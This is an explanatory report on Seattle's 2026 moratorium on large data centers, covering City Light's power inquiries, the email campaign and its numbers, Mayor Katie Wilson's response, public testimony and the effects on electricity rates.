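# Seattle's 2026 pause on large data centers: the email campaign, Mayor Katie Wilson's response and the law that followed

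## Seattle's city-owned power company and the five requests for electricity

On 9 June 2026 Seattle's City Council passed a one-year moratorium, a temporary legal ban, on new large data centers. The Seattle Times had reported on 10 April that four companies had approached Seattle City Light, the city-owned electric utility, about power for five data centers much bigger than any it served. Elected officials received more than 54,000 messages, according to Government Technology's *Data Center Developers Pull Seattle Plans Amid Opposition*. On 18 April Mayor Katie Wilson wrote on Facebook that her team was exploring a moratorium, the technology news site GeekWire reported. Two of the four companies had pulled out by the end of April, before the council had a bill to consider. In July the city adopted separate electricity rates for large new data centers.

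### Data centers, megawatts and peaks

A data center is a building that houses computers which store and process data for others, along with the cooling, batteries and backup generators that keep the computers running. At a committee meeting on 20 May, recorded in City Council Transcripts' *Land Use and Sustainability Committee* (2026), a staff member compared the term to the word "dog", because everyone pictures one but may have the wrong size in mind. He told councilmembers that a data center could be one floor of a downtown building or a warehouse in eastern Washington.

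Seattle has about 30 small data centers, according to Seattle City Council's *Councilmembers introducing moratorium on data centers in Seattle*. Some are co-location centers, whose owners rent space and power to many customers who bring their own machines. Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* (2026) lists 911 call centers, hospitals, universities and cancer researchers among their users. Companies build much larger ones, called hyperscale data centers, for cloud computing and AI. A typical data center uses 5 to 10 megawatts and a large one can exceed 100, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Who pays for AI?*.

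A megawatt (MW) is one million watts. It measures how fast a customer draws electricity at a given moment, much as miles per hour measure speed. Axios' *Seattle weighs pause on large data centers* put the five projects at up to "369 megawatts of electricity per day," but the "per day" is unnecessary because a megawatt is already a rate. Energy is power multiplied by time, so drawing 369 MW for a full day would use 8,856 megawatt-hours.

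Engineers size a connection in megavolt-amperes (MVA) rather than megawatts (MW). In an alternating-current system, the voltage and current can peak at different times. Part of the current then does no useful work, but the wires and transformers still have to carry it. Useful power in megawatts equals MVA times the "power factor", a number no greater than one. At a power factor of 0.95, a 20 MVA connection delivers 19 MW. The moratorium, City of Seattle's *An ordinance relating to land use and zoning* (2026), applies the term "data center" only to facilities with a capacity above 20 MVA.

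The difference between peak and average matters more, because the best-known claim about the five projects mixes the two. Average load is the mean rate at which customers draw power over a period such as a year, and it determines how much energy a utility has to find. Peak demand is the highest rate, and it determines how much power the lines, substations and power plants must be able to deliver at once. City Light's record peak came between 5 and 6 p.m. on 12 January 2024, during a cold snap. Seattle City Light (2024) reported it that month as 2,025 MW, while the utility's *2024 Annual Report* lists it as 2,027 MW.

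*Integrated Resource Plan 2026* (2026), Seattle City Light's 20-year supply plan, includes a table of the utility's power sources. City Light's dams and long-term contracts yielded 9,853,347 megawatt-hours in 2024, an average of about 1,120 MW over the leap year's 8,784 hours. Customers' average use may differ somewhat, because the table counts supply and City Light also buys and sells power on the market. The peak is nearly double the average.

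### Who decides what

City Light has supplied electricity since 1910 and has about 513,500 customers, some 461,000 of them residential. According to Seattle City Light's *Getting Ahead of Data Center Power Demands* (2026), its territory extends beyond Seattle to parts of Shoreline and Lake Forest Park to the north, parts of Tukwila, Renton, Burien, SeaTac and Normandy Park to the south, and some of unincorporated King County. When officials or reporters give a share of the electricity "the city" uses, they generally mean this whole territory.

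The utility cannot set its own prices. Its staff draft the rates and terms of service, the mayor's office reviews them, and the council passes them into law in a rate ordinance. The terms for large data centers followed this process in the spring of 2026. On 22 April, staff reported that the mayor's office had let the policy go forward as part of the ordinance, according to minutes in the packet for Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting* (2026). Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the mayor's office had also approved the rest of the rate package by early May.

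The Review Panel only advises. Its nine members are drawn from the utility's customers, with five nominated by the mayor and four by the council. In 2026 they included a finance manager at Amazon, a product marketing manager at Microsoft and the general manager of Sabey's Seattle campus, who held the seat for commercial customers. Sabey was one of the companies behind the five projects, and six of the nine people who spoke in the public comment period on 22 April objected to its seat on the panel.

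A data center developer in Seattle needs power from City Light and a building permit from the city's Department of Construction and Inspections, while one in Tukwila gets power from City Light but a permit from Tukwila. Seattle's council writes the city's land-use code, and the mayor signs the changes. The mayor can order studies on her own authority, as she did on 1 May when her office announced a report on the economic effects of data centers (Seattle Mayor's Office, 2026), but a moratorium requires an ordinance.

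### Dams, dry years and a forecast shortage

City Light gets most of its electricity from hydropower. In 2024, Boundary Dam, on the Pend Oreille River in the northeastern corner of the state, supplied 31 percent of its energy, and three dams on the Skagit River supplied another 15 percent. A contract with the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells power from the government's dams in the Northwest, supplied 43 percent. Most of the rest came from smaller hydropower contracts.

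This kept electricity cheap for decades, and in many years the dams produced more than the city needed. That surplus helps explain why developers came. They used to build where land and power cost least, usually far from cities, but many of those places have no spare power left. Pat Lynch, who leads the data center team at the real estate firm CBRE, told Kim of the Seattle Times that the availability of power now matters as much as its cost (*Five large data centers eyed for Seattle*).

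The surplus has become unreliable, though. When little snow falls in the mountains, less water reaches the dams, and City Light has to buy the missing power on the wholesale market. Other utilities in the region depend on the same weather, so City Light tends to buy when prices are high. In 2023, drought and high prices drained its $100 million reserve for these purchases. Staff moved $30 million from operating cash into the reserve in May and another $30 million in August. Without those transfers, the reserve would have had a $30 million deficit. Customers later paid a 4 percent surcharge, which ended on 31 March 2026. In April the state declared another drought emergency, and parts of Washington have had drought emergencies in seven of the last ten years, as Sundberg (2026) noted in *Seattle Advances Data Center Moratorium, Amid Public Backlash*.

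A new Bonneville contract that starts in October 2028 will increase this exposure. City Light will receive part of its power as a simulated "slice" of the federal dams' capability, so deliveries will vary more with the water year. The arrangement will also give City Light more freedom to match supply to demand on cold evenings.

The companies were requesting electricity from a utility that already expected to run short. For the 2026 supply plan, City Light tested its existing dams and contracts against 870 combinations of past weather and river flow. The industry standard allows one day in ten years on which supply falls short. Without new resources, the model projected two such days for 2030 conditions, 20 for 2035 and 207 for 2045. The risk is greatest in December and the other winter months, when a dry year can coincide with several days of cold. Neighboring utilities may be unable to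 help at such times. Seattle City Light's *How City Light Is Creating Our Energy Future* (2026) cites regional studies that found a risk of shortages across the Pacific Northwest in extreme weather.

To close the gap the plan recommends 1,711 MW of new wind, solar and battery capacity by 2035. Those are "nameplate" megawatts, the most the equipment can produce, and wind and solar farms usually produce far less. Kim wrote that City Light must nearly double its maximum generation by 2033, which probably reflects a similar figure (1,825 MW) in the utility's 2024 plan. It would be a mistake to conclude that demand is about to double. City Light's strategic plan for 2027 to 2032 has average demand growing by about 13 percent and the winter peak by 19 percent. (The plan dates the 13 percent to 2035 in one place and to the next six years in another.)

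These forecasts included data centers before the public heard of the five projects. The supply plan uses a November 2024 forecast with what City Light called "a realistic amount of data center growth", though its staff acknowledged that requests had since increased. In slides for a council committee in December 2025, Seattle City Light (2025) listed data centers among the large customers that would require investment in transmission. The forecast it finished around the same time includes new data center loads. In *Load Forecast and DSMPA Key Assumptions*, City Light's Diaz Duran and Hamilton (2026) told an advisory panel that data centers were partly offsetting the effect of slower electric vehicle sales. They nevertheless kept data centers out of the utility's energy-efficiency targets, partly because of "high load uncertainty".

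### From a first call to a building

That uncertainty arises because companies first approach the utility in confidence. When The Seattle Times first reported the requests, City Light cited nondisclosure agreements and would not name the four companies or their sites, though one of its executives named three of the companies some days later. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle, a climate group that helped organize the email campaign, objected that residents had to learn about the projects from a newspaper even though their city owns the utility.

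The utility then studies several requests together in what it calls a cluster study, which makes sense when they would draw on the same lines and substations. Andy Strong, the City Light executive in charge of engineering, described the study in KIRO 7's *Seattle AI data center boom could strain power supply, raise rates* as a planning exercise that shows a developer how City Light might deliver the power and gives "a very rough idea" of the cost. He called the designs at this stage very preliminary and very speculative.

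Once it has a cost estimate, the company requesting power decides whether to apply formally for service. The contract, new lines and substation equipment, and extra power supply all come after that application. So do the building permit and construction, which follow a separate process. City Light expected any of the projects to take years.

In April 2026, none of the five projects had reached the formal application stage. Kim reported on 10 April that City Light had recently sent the companies its estimates for the grid upgrades and expected them to decide within two or three months. About a week later, KIRO 7 reported that the developers were still in the cluster study. The two accounts differ slightly on how far the projects had progressed, but City Light told FOX 13 Seattle later that month that nobody had submitted a formal service request or committed to build. The "five proposed data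 centers" in the headlines were therefore still serious inquiries. "We only have so many engineers," Strong told Kim, and the time they spend on inquiries is unavailable for existing customers.

Many inquiries of this kind never result in a data center. Building an AI data center can cost more than $20 million per megawatt, according to The Daily Herald, a newspaper in Everett, north of Seattle. At that price, the five together would have cost over $7 billion. Because an inquiry costs little by comparison, developers ask several utilities for power and compare the terms, and market analysts told Kim that developers propose many more projects than they build. This practice also distorts forecasts of electricity demand. In draft findings published by the Washington State Department of Revenue (2025), a state working group warned that forecasts can "double count" growth and lead utilities to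 build too much, at their customers' expense.

The experience of Snohomish County's public utility, City Light's neighbor to the north, gives some idea of the odds that a large inquiry will lead to service. Over five years it received about four large inquiries a year, for between 3.5 and 150 MW. It serves or will serve nine large customers, none of which is a data center or exceeds 20 MW.

### Four companies and 369 megawatts

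Strong named three of the four companies to KIRO in mid-April. Prologis, a San Francisco real estate trust, specializes in warehouses and owns a lot of industrial land around Seattle. Equinix, of Redwood City, California, operates data centers worldwide, and its clients include Amazon's cloud business. Sabey is a family-run developer from Tukwila, just south of Seattle, with most of its data centers around Quincy in eastern Washington, according to *$220M data-center plan emerges in Duwamish area* (Miller, 2026). All three build or run space for others, so other companies could have ended up using the machines.

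The fourth company had already left, and its name has not been made public. Microsoft and Amazon both denied being the company. Strong also said it was not Microsoft, but he said he did not know whether the company had been working with Microsoft.

| Date (2026) | What changed | Companies left | Projects left | Maximum demand left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | The Seattle Times reports the requests | 4 | 5 | 369 MW |
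| Within a week | Unnamed company cancels (52 MW) | 3 | 4 | 317 MW |
| 30 April | Sabey announces its withdrawal (68 MW) | 2 | 3 | 249 MW |

The five projects were roughly 52, 54, 68, 75 and 120 MW. City Light gave the total as 369 MW before the first company left and 317 MW afterwards, so that company's project was 52 MW. FOX 13 Seattle was told that the four remaining projects ranged from 54 to 120 MW. Sabey's was 68 MW, so the 54 and 120 MW projects were among those proposed by Equinix and Prologis, and the last project must have been about 75 MW. Which company proposed each of the 54, 75 and 120 MW projects is not public.

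Nor were all five in Seattle. Sabey wanted its 68 MW for its existing campus in Tukwila. Of the three projects that remained in May, Sundberg placed two in SoDo, the industrial district south of downtown Seattle, and one in Tukwila. At least two of the five "Seattle" data centers would thus have stood outside the city limits, on City Light's wires but beyond the reach of Seattle's building rules. (A plan for a $220 million data center that an engineering firm filed with the city in late April, for a client it did not name, belongs to a later stage of the story.)

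There is little evidence that public outcry caused the two withdrawals, though the headline "Data Center Developers Pull Seattle Plans Amid Opposition" suggests it did. No reason was given for the unnamed company's withdrawal; City Light said only that it had canceled. Sabey said that its project "did not have a clear path forward and was no longer viable". The company said it knew of the debate in Seattle, but that "internal design constraints" had made the project impractical.

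The outcry may have contributed to the two companies' decisions to leave, but nothing either has said shows that it did. A company has an obvious motive for not admitting that protesters made it leave, and "no clear path forward" could refer to politics as well as engineering. But a Seattle moratorium could not have stopped a building in Tukwila. Both companies also left shortly after City Light sent out its cost estimates and made it known that large data centers would probably have to find their own power and pay for their own grid upgrades. Either the estimates or those requirements could end a marginal project without a campaign.

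### Is it really a third of the city?

The five data centers would draw at most 369 MW, which is 33 percent of Seattle's average load of 1,120 MW and 18 percent of its record peak of 2,027 MW. Nearly every account of the episode repeats that they would use about a third as much electricity as Seattle, but that figure compares the data centers' maximum demand with everyone else's average demand.

For the grid on a cold January evening, 18 percent is the fairer figure because it compares one maximum with another. For the energy City Light would have to find over a year, a third is the right figure, but it is an upper limit because it assumes that all five data centers run at full power day and night. Kim noted in the original article that customers rarely do. If they averaged 70 percent of their maximum (an assumption, for illustration), the share would be 23 percent.

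Even the lower numbers are large for this utility. At full load, the five would use about 3.2 million megawatt-hours a year, more than Boundary Dam produced in 2024. The 13 percent growth in City Light's strategic plan is about 145 MW of average load, and that growth already includes some data centers. The three projects that remained after April had a combined maximum of 249 MW, which is 22 percent of the utility's average load and 12 percent of its peak.

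The comparison also became larger as people repeated it. At a Review Panel meeting on 17 June, a resident said that the five could take up to a third of the energy used in Washington, according to Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting Minutes* (2026). The state uses many times as much energy as City Light's customers do.

Kim's other comparison, that the five could consume "nearly 10 times more power" than the 30 existing data centers, is harder to check because the article does not give the existing load. The ratio implies about 40 MW for all 30, or 1.3 MW each. City Light's rate tables allow a rough test. They include an example data center, in the class with the highest demand, that would pay about $1.07 million a month in 2027. Even at the peak price for every kilowatt-hour, that bill would mean an average draw of more than 11 MW. If the example is a real customer and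 one of the 30, the other 29 would average about 1 MW each, which is possible for facilities that occupy part of an office building. The ratio therefore depends heavily on which buildings are counted, and the city's own descriptions differ. The council's April announcement describes the small data centers as "across the city", while the findings in the moratorium ordinance place them all downtown. If 40 MW is roughly right, the smallest of the five projects would by itself have used more power than all the existing data centers combined.

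Comparisons with homes vary even more, and the city's own figures differ. The council's announcement equated 369 MW with about 300,000 homes, or 1.2 kilowatts (kW) a home. City Light, explaining its new terms for data centers, equated 10 MVA with about 2,000 homes, or 5 kW a home. At that rate, the five projects would use as much power as about 74,000 homes.

The lower figure per home looks like average use. In City Light's sample bills, a house with electric heat uses 841 kilowatt-hours a month, an average of 1.15 kW. City Light does not explain the 5 kW figure, but it would fit what a home can draw when the heating and the oven are on together. An apartment with electric heat averages about 0.6 kW, so 369 MW would cover some 580,000 apartments, more than City Light's total number of residential customers. Average use is the better basis for comparing energy because data centers run day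 and night, and it makes the council's 300,000 a reasonable upper figure for houses with electric heat.

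## The email campaign and the mayor's response

Three local groups were already organizing around data centers when Kim's article appeared in The Seattle Times on 10 April: 350 Seattle, a climate justice group; Troublemakers, an activist group; and the Seattle chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America (Seattle DSA). Sundberg reported that since autumn 2025 they had held panels and discussions about AI in the city and supported communities elsewhere in Washington that were fighting large data centers. Kim's article gave them a local case, which they used to ask people to email the mayor and the council.

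### A video and a form letter

A video about the news by Evan Sutton, an organizer with Troublemakers, drew more than 32,000 views on TikTok, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Seattle mayor responds to growing concerns surrounding data center proposals*. Sutton argued that the companies were coming for cheap hydropower, that household electricity rates had soared wherever they had built, and that drought had made the dams less dependable. Lauren Redfield, who co-chairs a working group at Seattle DSA, said the region already needed more power and should put its growing population first.

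The emails came from a form letter on Action Network, a website that advocacy groups use to run campaigns. Each time a supporter fills in the form, the site emails the officials the organizers chose, according to Friends of the Earth's *Creating a Letter Campaign in Action Network*. KIRO 7's *Pushback swiftly grows against data center proposal in Seattle* (2026) reported more than 37,000 letters in about 30 hours. KIRO 7 published that figure on 20 April, but it must have been a few days old, because Sutton had told FOX 13 Seattle on 18 April that the total was above 54,000. The letter therefore probably went online around the middle of that week, some days after Kim's article.

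### Checking the letter

The text, 350 Seattle's *No New Data Centers in Seattle*, argues in a few short paragraphs that the region's water, power and space are already stretched thin, and that five large AI data centers would need as much electricity as a third of the city. It warns of higher rates and emissions and threats to the water supply and the grid. It objects that nondisclosure agreements hide who the companies are and where they want to build.

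350 Seattle's letter wrongly said that the five would use "30 times more energy" than the existing local data centers. Kim's figure was nearly 10 times more than the 30 existing facilities, so somebody most likely mixed up the two numbers. If 30 times were right, all the existing data centers together would draw about 12 MW, and the single example data center in City Light's rate tables would account for nearly all of that. The claim is also wrong as a comparison of individual buildings, because the five would average 74 MW each, more than 50 times the roughly 1.3 MW of an existing one. Krieg quoted the line without correcting it in *Seattle To Explore Moratorium On Data Centers*, in the local outlet The Burner.

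Other claims are more accurate but need qualification. The "third of the city" figure compares the data centers' maximum power use with everyone else's average use. The complaint about secrecy was accurate when 350 Seattle wrote it, but within days a City Light executive named three of the four companies. Calling the projects AI data centers was a reasonable guess, since Kim had linked them to the AI boom, but nobody had disclosed whose machines they would hold. Whether data centers raise other customers' rates depends on the utility's terms, which City Light was then rewriting.

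The letter's demands are also inconsistent. It urges the city to say no to these data centers "and to any future ones", which amounts to a permanent ban, and then asks for a moratorium, which is temporary. According to The Guardian's *Seattle, home to Amazon and Microsoft, poised to pass moratorium*, activists chose a moratorium because they thought a one-year pause could attract a larger coalition than a ban and might have the same result. Ben Jones, 350 Seattle's communications director, reasoned that if the AI market crashed during the pause, the companies would probably never build the data centers.

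The coalition had grown by 19 May, when 27 organizations signed a letter to the council, published by Food & Water Watch (2026), a national environmental group. The signatories included the Seattle Education Association and UNITE HERE Local 8, a hospitality workers' union. Their wording was milder than the form letter's. They wanted time to consider under what circumstances, "if any", new data centers would benefit the city.

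### About 98,000 emails, perhaps 10,000 people

The campaign's totals count messages, and one person could account for many of them. Action Network shows organizers how many letters each recipient has received and the total for all recipients, according to its *Downloading the target report*. If the form went to the mayor and all nine Seattle councilmembers, each person who used it added ten letters to the total.

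| Date (2026) | Messages | Who gave the count | Senders, if each wrote to ten officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly before 18 April | more than 37,000 | KIRO 7 | about 3,700 |
| 18 April | more than 54,000 | Sutton, to FOX 13 Seattle | about 5,400 |
| 21 April | more than 60,000 | Krieg | about 6,000 |
| 20 May | 93,270 | Jones, to Sundberg | about 9,300 |
| 9 June | more than 98,000 | Councilmembers, as GeekWire reported | about 9,800 |

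The last column is an estimate, but good evidence supports it. In early June, the office of Eddie Lin, who chairs the council's land use committee, told The Guardian that he had received more than 10,000 emails in favor of the moratorium. If ten inboxes each received that many, the total would be about 100,000, close to the figure councilmembers cited a few days later. Jones's exact figure of 93,270 is also divisible by ten, though there is a one in ten chance of that happening by coincidence.

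The best guess is that around 10,000 people wrote, perhaps somewhat fewer, since some may have sent the letter more than once. Lin's office said its emails came from local residents. The platform records each sender's city and postal code, but none of the published totals separates Seattle residents from people elsewhere.

Ten thousand is still a lot of people for a land-use question in one city, equal to about 2 percent of City Light's residential accounts. But it does not support Lin's statement on 9 June that the council had heard from "tens of thousands of residents", unless many others wrote or called outside the campaign. Gizmodo understated the volume, reporting that Wilson and the council together received 10,000 emails, when Lin alone received that many.

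More than half of the messages had arrived by 18 April. If the estimate is right, about 5,400 people wrote in the first few days and about 4,400 in the next seven weeks.

Congressional offices usually tally form letters by topic, according to the American Historical Association, a scholarly society. Once the tally reaches a certain level, a staff member researches the issue, writes a memo and drafts a reply. On this account, a large number of letters mainly draws attention to a subject that would otherwise compete with hundreds of others. The association considers letters very effective as one part of a larger strategy, but it runs letter campaigns itself and has an obvious interest in people believing that. Its account may also apply less well to Seattle, because congressional offices have more staff and more mail than a city councilmember does.

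As part of a larger strategy, the Seattle groups met with city politicians and held information sessions for them. They also used an event page, *No New Data Centers in Seattle at City Council* (2026), to call supporters to City Hall on 20 May, when two committees were due to meet.

### What Wilson said, and when

Katie Wilson had been mayor for less than four months when the emails began, having narrowly beaten the incumbent, Bruce Harrell, in November 2025. She is a Democrat who calls herself a democratic socialist, and she co-founded the Transit Riders Union, a Seattle advocacy group. Her politics were therefore fairly close to those of the campaigners.

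Wilson's first response was cautious. In her 18 April *Statement on data centers*, she wrote that the city "has not authorized nor permitted any new data centers" but that the prospect of massive ones had caused "understandably intense public alarm". She said she shared concerns about environmental justice, economic resilience and costs to ratepayers. Her team was working with City Light, the council and others on long-term policies, "including exploring a moratorium on siting new centers". She did not say how long a moratorium might last, what size of data center it would cover, or whether she would support one.

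Two councilmembers seem to have raised the idea of a moratorium before Wilson did, although GeekWire later credited her with suggesting it first. Sutton told FOX 13 Seattle on 18 April that Lin and Alexis Mercedes Rinck had announced about two days earlier that they were exploring one.

By 1 May Wilson had a more definite position. The day before, Lin, Debora Juarez and Council President Joy Hollingsworth had announced that they would introduce a moratorium bill. In Seattle Mayor's Office's *Mayor Wilson identifies initial steps for action on data centers*, her office backed a one-year moratorium on new or expanded data centers of 10 MW or more. (The council eventually chose a limit of 20 MVA. All five of the April projects were far above either figure.) Her office then listed four further steps:

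1. City Light would finish its policy for large-load data centers, so that residents would not bear the costs of infrastructure and extra power.
2. City Light and Seattle Public Utilities, which runs the water system, would survey practices around the country and propose rates and any legislation needed within several months.
3. The city would make state regulation of large data centers a priority for the 2027 legislative session.
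4. The city would prepare a report on the economic effects of data centers, including where they would probably go if Seattle permanently banned or restricted them.

The statement ended with a set of environmental and health claims drawn from a policy toolkit by AI Now, a research institute.

Wilson could order the studies and choose what the city lobbied for, but the rates and the moratorium needed the council's approval. The ordinance needed votes from three-quarters of the council, or seven of its nine members, to take effect immediately as an emergency measure. All nine voted for it on 9 June. Wilson signed it on 11 June, according to the legislative record for Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 127447* (2026).

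Wilson explained her reasons more fully to The Guardian shortly before the vote. She said the Seattle Times report was "the first that I, as the mayor, had heard about this." She and much of the council had readily backed a pause, she said, partly because they knew it had "really strong public support". But she also said it was unclear whether Seattle should ever want a large data center, and that the pause would let the city work out whether data centers were a good use of urban land. If they were, the city might ask developers to pay for public benefits such as affordable housing or transit, as cities sometimes do with development "of questionable value to the community". She also thought the local economy depended too heavily on a tech industry with an uncertain future.

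Wilson's remark that she learned of the plans from the press fits the other evidence, although it is odd for the mayor of a city that owns its utility to find out that way. Kim reported on 10 April that City Light planned to send its new contract terms to the mayor's office "soon". About a week later, KIRO 7 reported that the utility was reviewing a draft with Wilson. City Light had therefore studied the companies' requests and estimated their costs before the mayor, by her own account, knew of them.

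### Testimony from May to July

On 20 May the land use committee heard public comment in the morning, and Juarez's committee, which oversees City Light, met in the afternoon. The Guardian counted more than 50 people speaking for the moratorium that day and none against it. In the morning transcript from City Council Transcripts, about 18 people spoke about data centers, all of them critically. Most of the other morning speakers had come to talk about a bill to limit environmental appeals.

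Jake Douglas, speaking for UNITE HERE Local 8, said that most of its members were low-income immigrants and people of color, and that housekeepers, cooks and servers would bear the cost of higher electricity prices. Neil Patel, a board member of the Georgetown Business Association who had worked at Google and Amazon, argued that a well-designed data center needs hardly any staff. Audrey Wang Gosselin, an electrical engineer who specializes in power and renewable energy, told the committee that the grid was not ready for large data centers. She also disclosed that she sits on 350 Seattle's board.

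A few speakers disagreed about the remedy. Steve Rubstello thought the city could limit data centers simply by charging them properly for electricity and enforcing noise rules. Another man warned against relying on regulation at all because he thought the companies would break the rules and apologize later.

More than 50 people testified before the final vote on 9 June, and GeekWire reported that none spoke in favor of data centers. Many wanted a permanent ban, including members of the congressional campaign of Kshama Sawant, a socialist and former councilmember. Because the council had passed an emergency measure, it had to hold a public hearing within 60 days. At that hearing, on 15 July, nearly every speaker urged the council to keep the restrictions, according to KIRO 7's *‘Ban data centers entirely’* (2026). Some called for an outright ban, and one said that data centers should be banned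 unless they pay for new renewable power and grid improvements.

Such testimony is a poor measure of opinion across the city, because the organizers had asked their supporters to come and several speakers belonged to the groups running the campaign. A better guide is a Gallup survey from March, in which seven in ten Americans opposed AI data centers in their area and nearly half strongly opposed them. The survey was national, so it cannot settle what Seattle thought, but it makes it less likely that the speakers were a small, unrepresentative minority.

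Opponents made their case elsewhere. Joe Nguyen, who heads the Seattle Metropolitan Chamber of Commerce, told Axios (2026) that the city's policies risked being "more symbolic than they are functional" because the projects could move and use as much power in another place. In August, The Seattle Times' opinion piece *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026) accepted the council's concerns as legitimate but argued that rates, water standards and noise rules could address them, and that the city could study data centers without stopping applications.

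Several councilmembers were also worried about looking hostile to technology. "We're not trying to hinder growth in our city," Hollingsworth said on 20 May, as GeekWire reported. Bob Kettle defended what he called traditional data centers, including one downtown that he said heats half a dozen nearby buildings. Juarez's position is less clear. At the council's first discussion of the legislation, she guessed that her colleagues would not want businesses to think the city was uninterested in AI. On 9 June she drew cheers by saying she would halt AI and data center development entirely if she could. In a Seattle City Council press release the same day, she noted that the moratorium "does not stop AI or data centers."

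### The Amazon employees

Three Amazon engineers testified on 3 June, the day the committees approved the moratorium. They belong to Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, a staff group that asked the company in a November 2025 open letter to slow its AI rollout and run all its data centers on renewable energy. More than 1,200 Amazon employees signed the letter.

In *‘Big Tech is desperate’*, Rogelberg (2026) reported the views of two Amazon employees. Patrick Schloesser contrasted Amazon's planned $200 billion in capital spending with the 30,000 corporate employees "the leaders at my company" had laid off in eight months. He wanted tech companies to offset their energy use with renewable power and to pay a tax whenever they made large layoffs. Liesl Wigand argued that local governments should set the terms for new data centers. Neither they nor their colleague Darius Irani called for an outright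 ban. Amazon responded that it respected its employees' right to voice their opinions and had no plans to build data centers within the city limits.

Two weeks later the employees accused Amazon of retaliation. In a letter of 18 June to the Seattle Office for Civil Rights, their lawyers wrote that a human resources investigator had called each of them to a separate video meeting about their testimony. The investigator told them that the investigation could lead to discipline, and told one that this could include dismissal, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Carrier Management (2026). Irani described being asked the same questions "over and over", Halverson reported in *Amazon employees say they were interrogated over data center comments*. The complaint relies on the city's fair employment practices ordinance. All three employees had alluded to the ordinance's protection against retaliation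 before testifying.

Amazon did not deny that it was investigating. Its spokesperson, Margaret Callahan, said that employees may talk about their working environment but may not represent the company without following certain procedures. She said that, on a closer look, the three employees might have testified "in their capacity as Amazonians" rather than as private individuals. She also said that Amazon does not tolerate retaliation and had no plans to fire them, though it might act if it found they had violated its policies.

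Schloesser named Amazon and, moments later, spoke of "my company", which seems to contradict the lawyers' claim that the three "made no mention of their employer". But mentioning an employer is different from speaking on its behalf, and listeners are unlikely to mistake someone who criticizes Amazon's layoffs at a public hearing for its representative. The employees also have some reason to be suspicious, because Amazon fired two of the group's leaders in 2020 over what it called policy violations. In June the civil rights office had yet to rule on the complaint.

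### Did the emails move the city?

Officials said that public pressure mattered. The council attributed its vote to "immense public outcry". When Seattle City Council announced the bill on 30 April, Lin said that thousands of Seattleites had made their voices heard. Jones told Sundberg that the campaigners had heard "over and over again" that the quantity of public input was what motivated the council. These statements may overstate the effect of that pressure, because politicians like to present their decisions as answers to the public, and an organizer has a motive to believe that his campaign worked.

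The speed of the city's response is more persuasive. Wilson issued her statement eight days after Kim's article, the bill was announced after 20 days, and the council held its final vote after 60. On 20 May Rinck said she still lacked answers to many of the questions she had raised at the first meeting, but accepted this because the council was moving quickly. Lin said the city had needed to come up with a size limit fast, so it took the bill's limit largely from a proposal in the state legislature. But Hollingsworth said the bill was "not a knee-jerk reaction".

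She had a point, because some of the work began before the campaign. City Light was already rewriting its terms for large customers when the news broke, and Hollingsworth told Krieg in April that Juarez had been working on the issue for three months. The effect of the emails is also hard to separate from that of the news itself, which alarmed Wilson too.

Kim's article mentioned new contract terms but no pause on construction. The first public signs of a moratorium came about a week later, around the time thousands of people were specifically asking for one. The campaign probably helped make a moratorium the city's first response and bring it to a vote within two months, though it probably didn't prompt the city's interest in data centers. Without the emails, Seattle might well have adopted the new electricity terms and carried out its studies while still accepting applications.

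The campaigners had less influence over how far the law went. Their form letter demanded that the council refuse all future data centers, but the council paused only large ones, for a year, and let existing ones expand. *Seattle's Historic Moratorium Didn't Stop This Data Center* (Krieg, 2026) reports that in October activists were still trying to delay a project that the moratorium had not stopped.

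## Who would pay for the power

The campaign's form letter warned of higher electricity rates, and councilmembers gave the same reason for the moratorium. "Seattleites should not be subsidizing record profits of large corporations," Lin said in a Seattle City Council statement on 9 June. Whether a new data center raises or lowers other customers' bills depends mostly on whether it pays less or more than the cost of serving it.

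Seattle City Light explained to the mayor's staff in April how it sets prices. It adds up the money it needs from customers, divides that sum among groups called rate classes, and sets charges to collect each group's share. The total covers both cheap power from old dams and newer, costlier supplies, so customers pay something close to an average. Because the dams don't produce more when a large customer arrives, City Light has to buy or build the extra supply at current prices. If the new customer pays only the average, everyone's rates rise to cover the rest, which is called cross-subsidization.

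A 1980 federal law makes the difference larger. Bonneville sells power to public utilities at a low "preference rate", but that rate does not cover a new customer who uses 10 average megawatts or more, according to Tacoma Public Utilities' *Resolution No. U-11413* (2023). (An average megawatt is one megawatt drawn around the clock for a year, or 8,760 megawatt-hours.) City Light buys from Bonneville on the same terms, so it too would have to find more expensive power for a data center of the size developers proposed in April.

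Wires carry a different risk because the utility has to build any new substation and lines a large customer needs before it sells any power. If City Light recovered that cost through rates over 30 years and the customer closed after five, the remaining customers would spend 25 years paying for equipment they may not need. Regulators call this a stranded cost. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey v 3.0* (2026) lists special rates for large customers and rules on line extensions among the tools for dealing with stranded costs and cross-subsidies.

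A data center can also lower other customers' bills. Much of a utility's spending, such as on poles, billing systems and debt on old dams, barely changes when it sells more electricity. If a data center pays more than the added cost of serving it, the surplus helps cover those fixed costs. Data centers are well suited to this because they run day and night, so they buy a lot of energy for each megawatt of wiring they need. A utility with spare cheap power would probably gain from one. City Light had such power in many past years, but it now expects to run short.

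### A 50-megawatt example

This example is illustrative but uses City Light's own prices where possible. A 50 MW data center running at 80 percent of its maximum uses 350,400 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. If each MWh costs City Light $30 more than it recovers through the data center's rate, the utility falls about $10.5 million short each year.

Other customers would have to make up the shortfall. A Seattle City Light breakdown from around 2017 puts annual sales at about 9.25 million MWh. That figure is old but consistent with the 9.85 million MWh the utility's sources supplied in 2024. Spread evenly over those sales, the shortfall would add 0.11 cents to each kilowatt-hour (kWh). A house with electric heat would pay 96 cents more a month, and an apartment with electric heat would pay 53 cents more. For comparison, Seattle City Council's *City Council passes Strauss proposal to dramatically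 reduce utility costs* estimates that extending bill discounts to 31,000 more low-income households costs City Light customers an average of 50 cents a month.

| New data centers, at 80 percent of maximum | Energy a year | Shortfall at $30 per MWh | Added cost per kWh | House with electric heat, per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 50 MW | 350,400 MWh | $10.5 million | 0.11¢ | $0.96 |
| The three projects left after April (249 MW) | 1.74 million MWh | $52 million | 0.57¢ | $4.76 |
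| All five April projects (369 MW) | 2.59 million MWh | $78 million | 0.84¢ | $7.05 |

The lower rows probably understate the effect, because a utility that needs more power has to accept more expensive offers.

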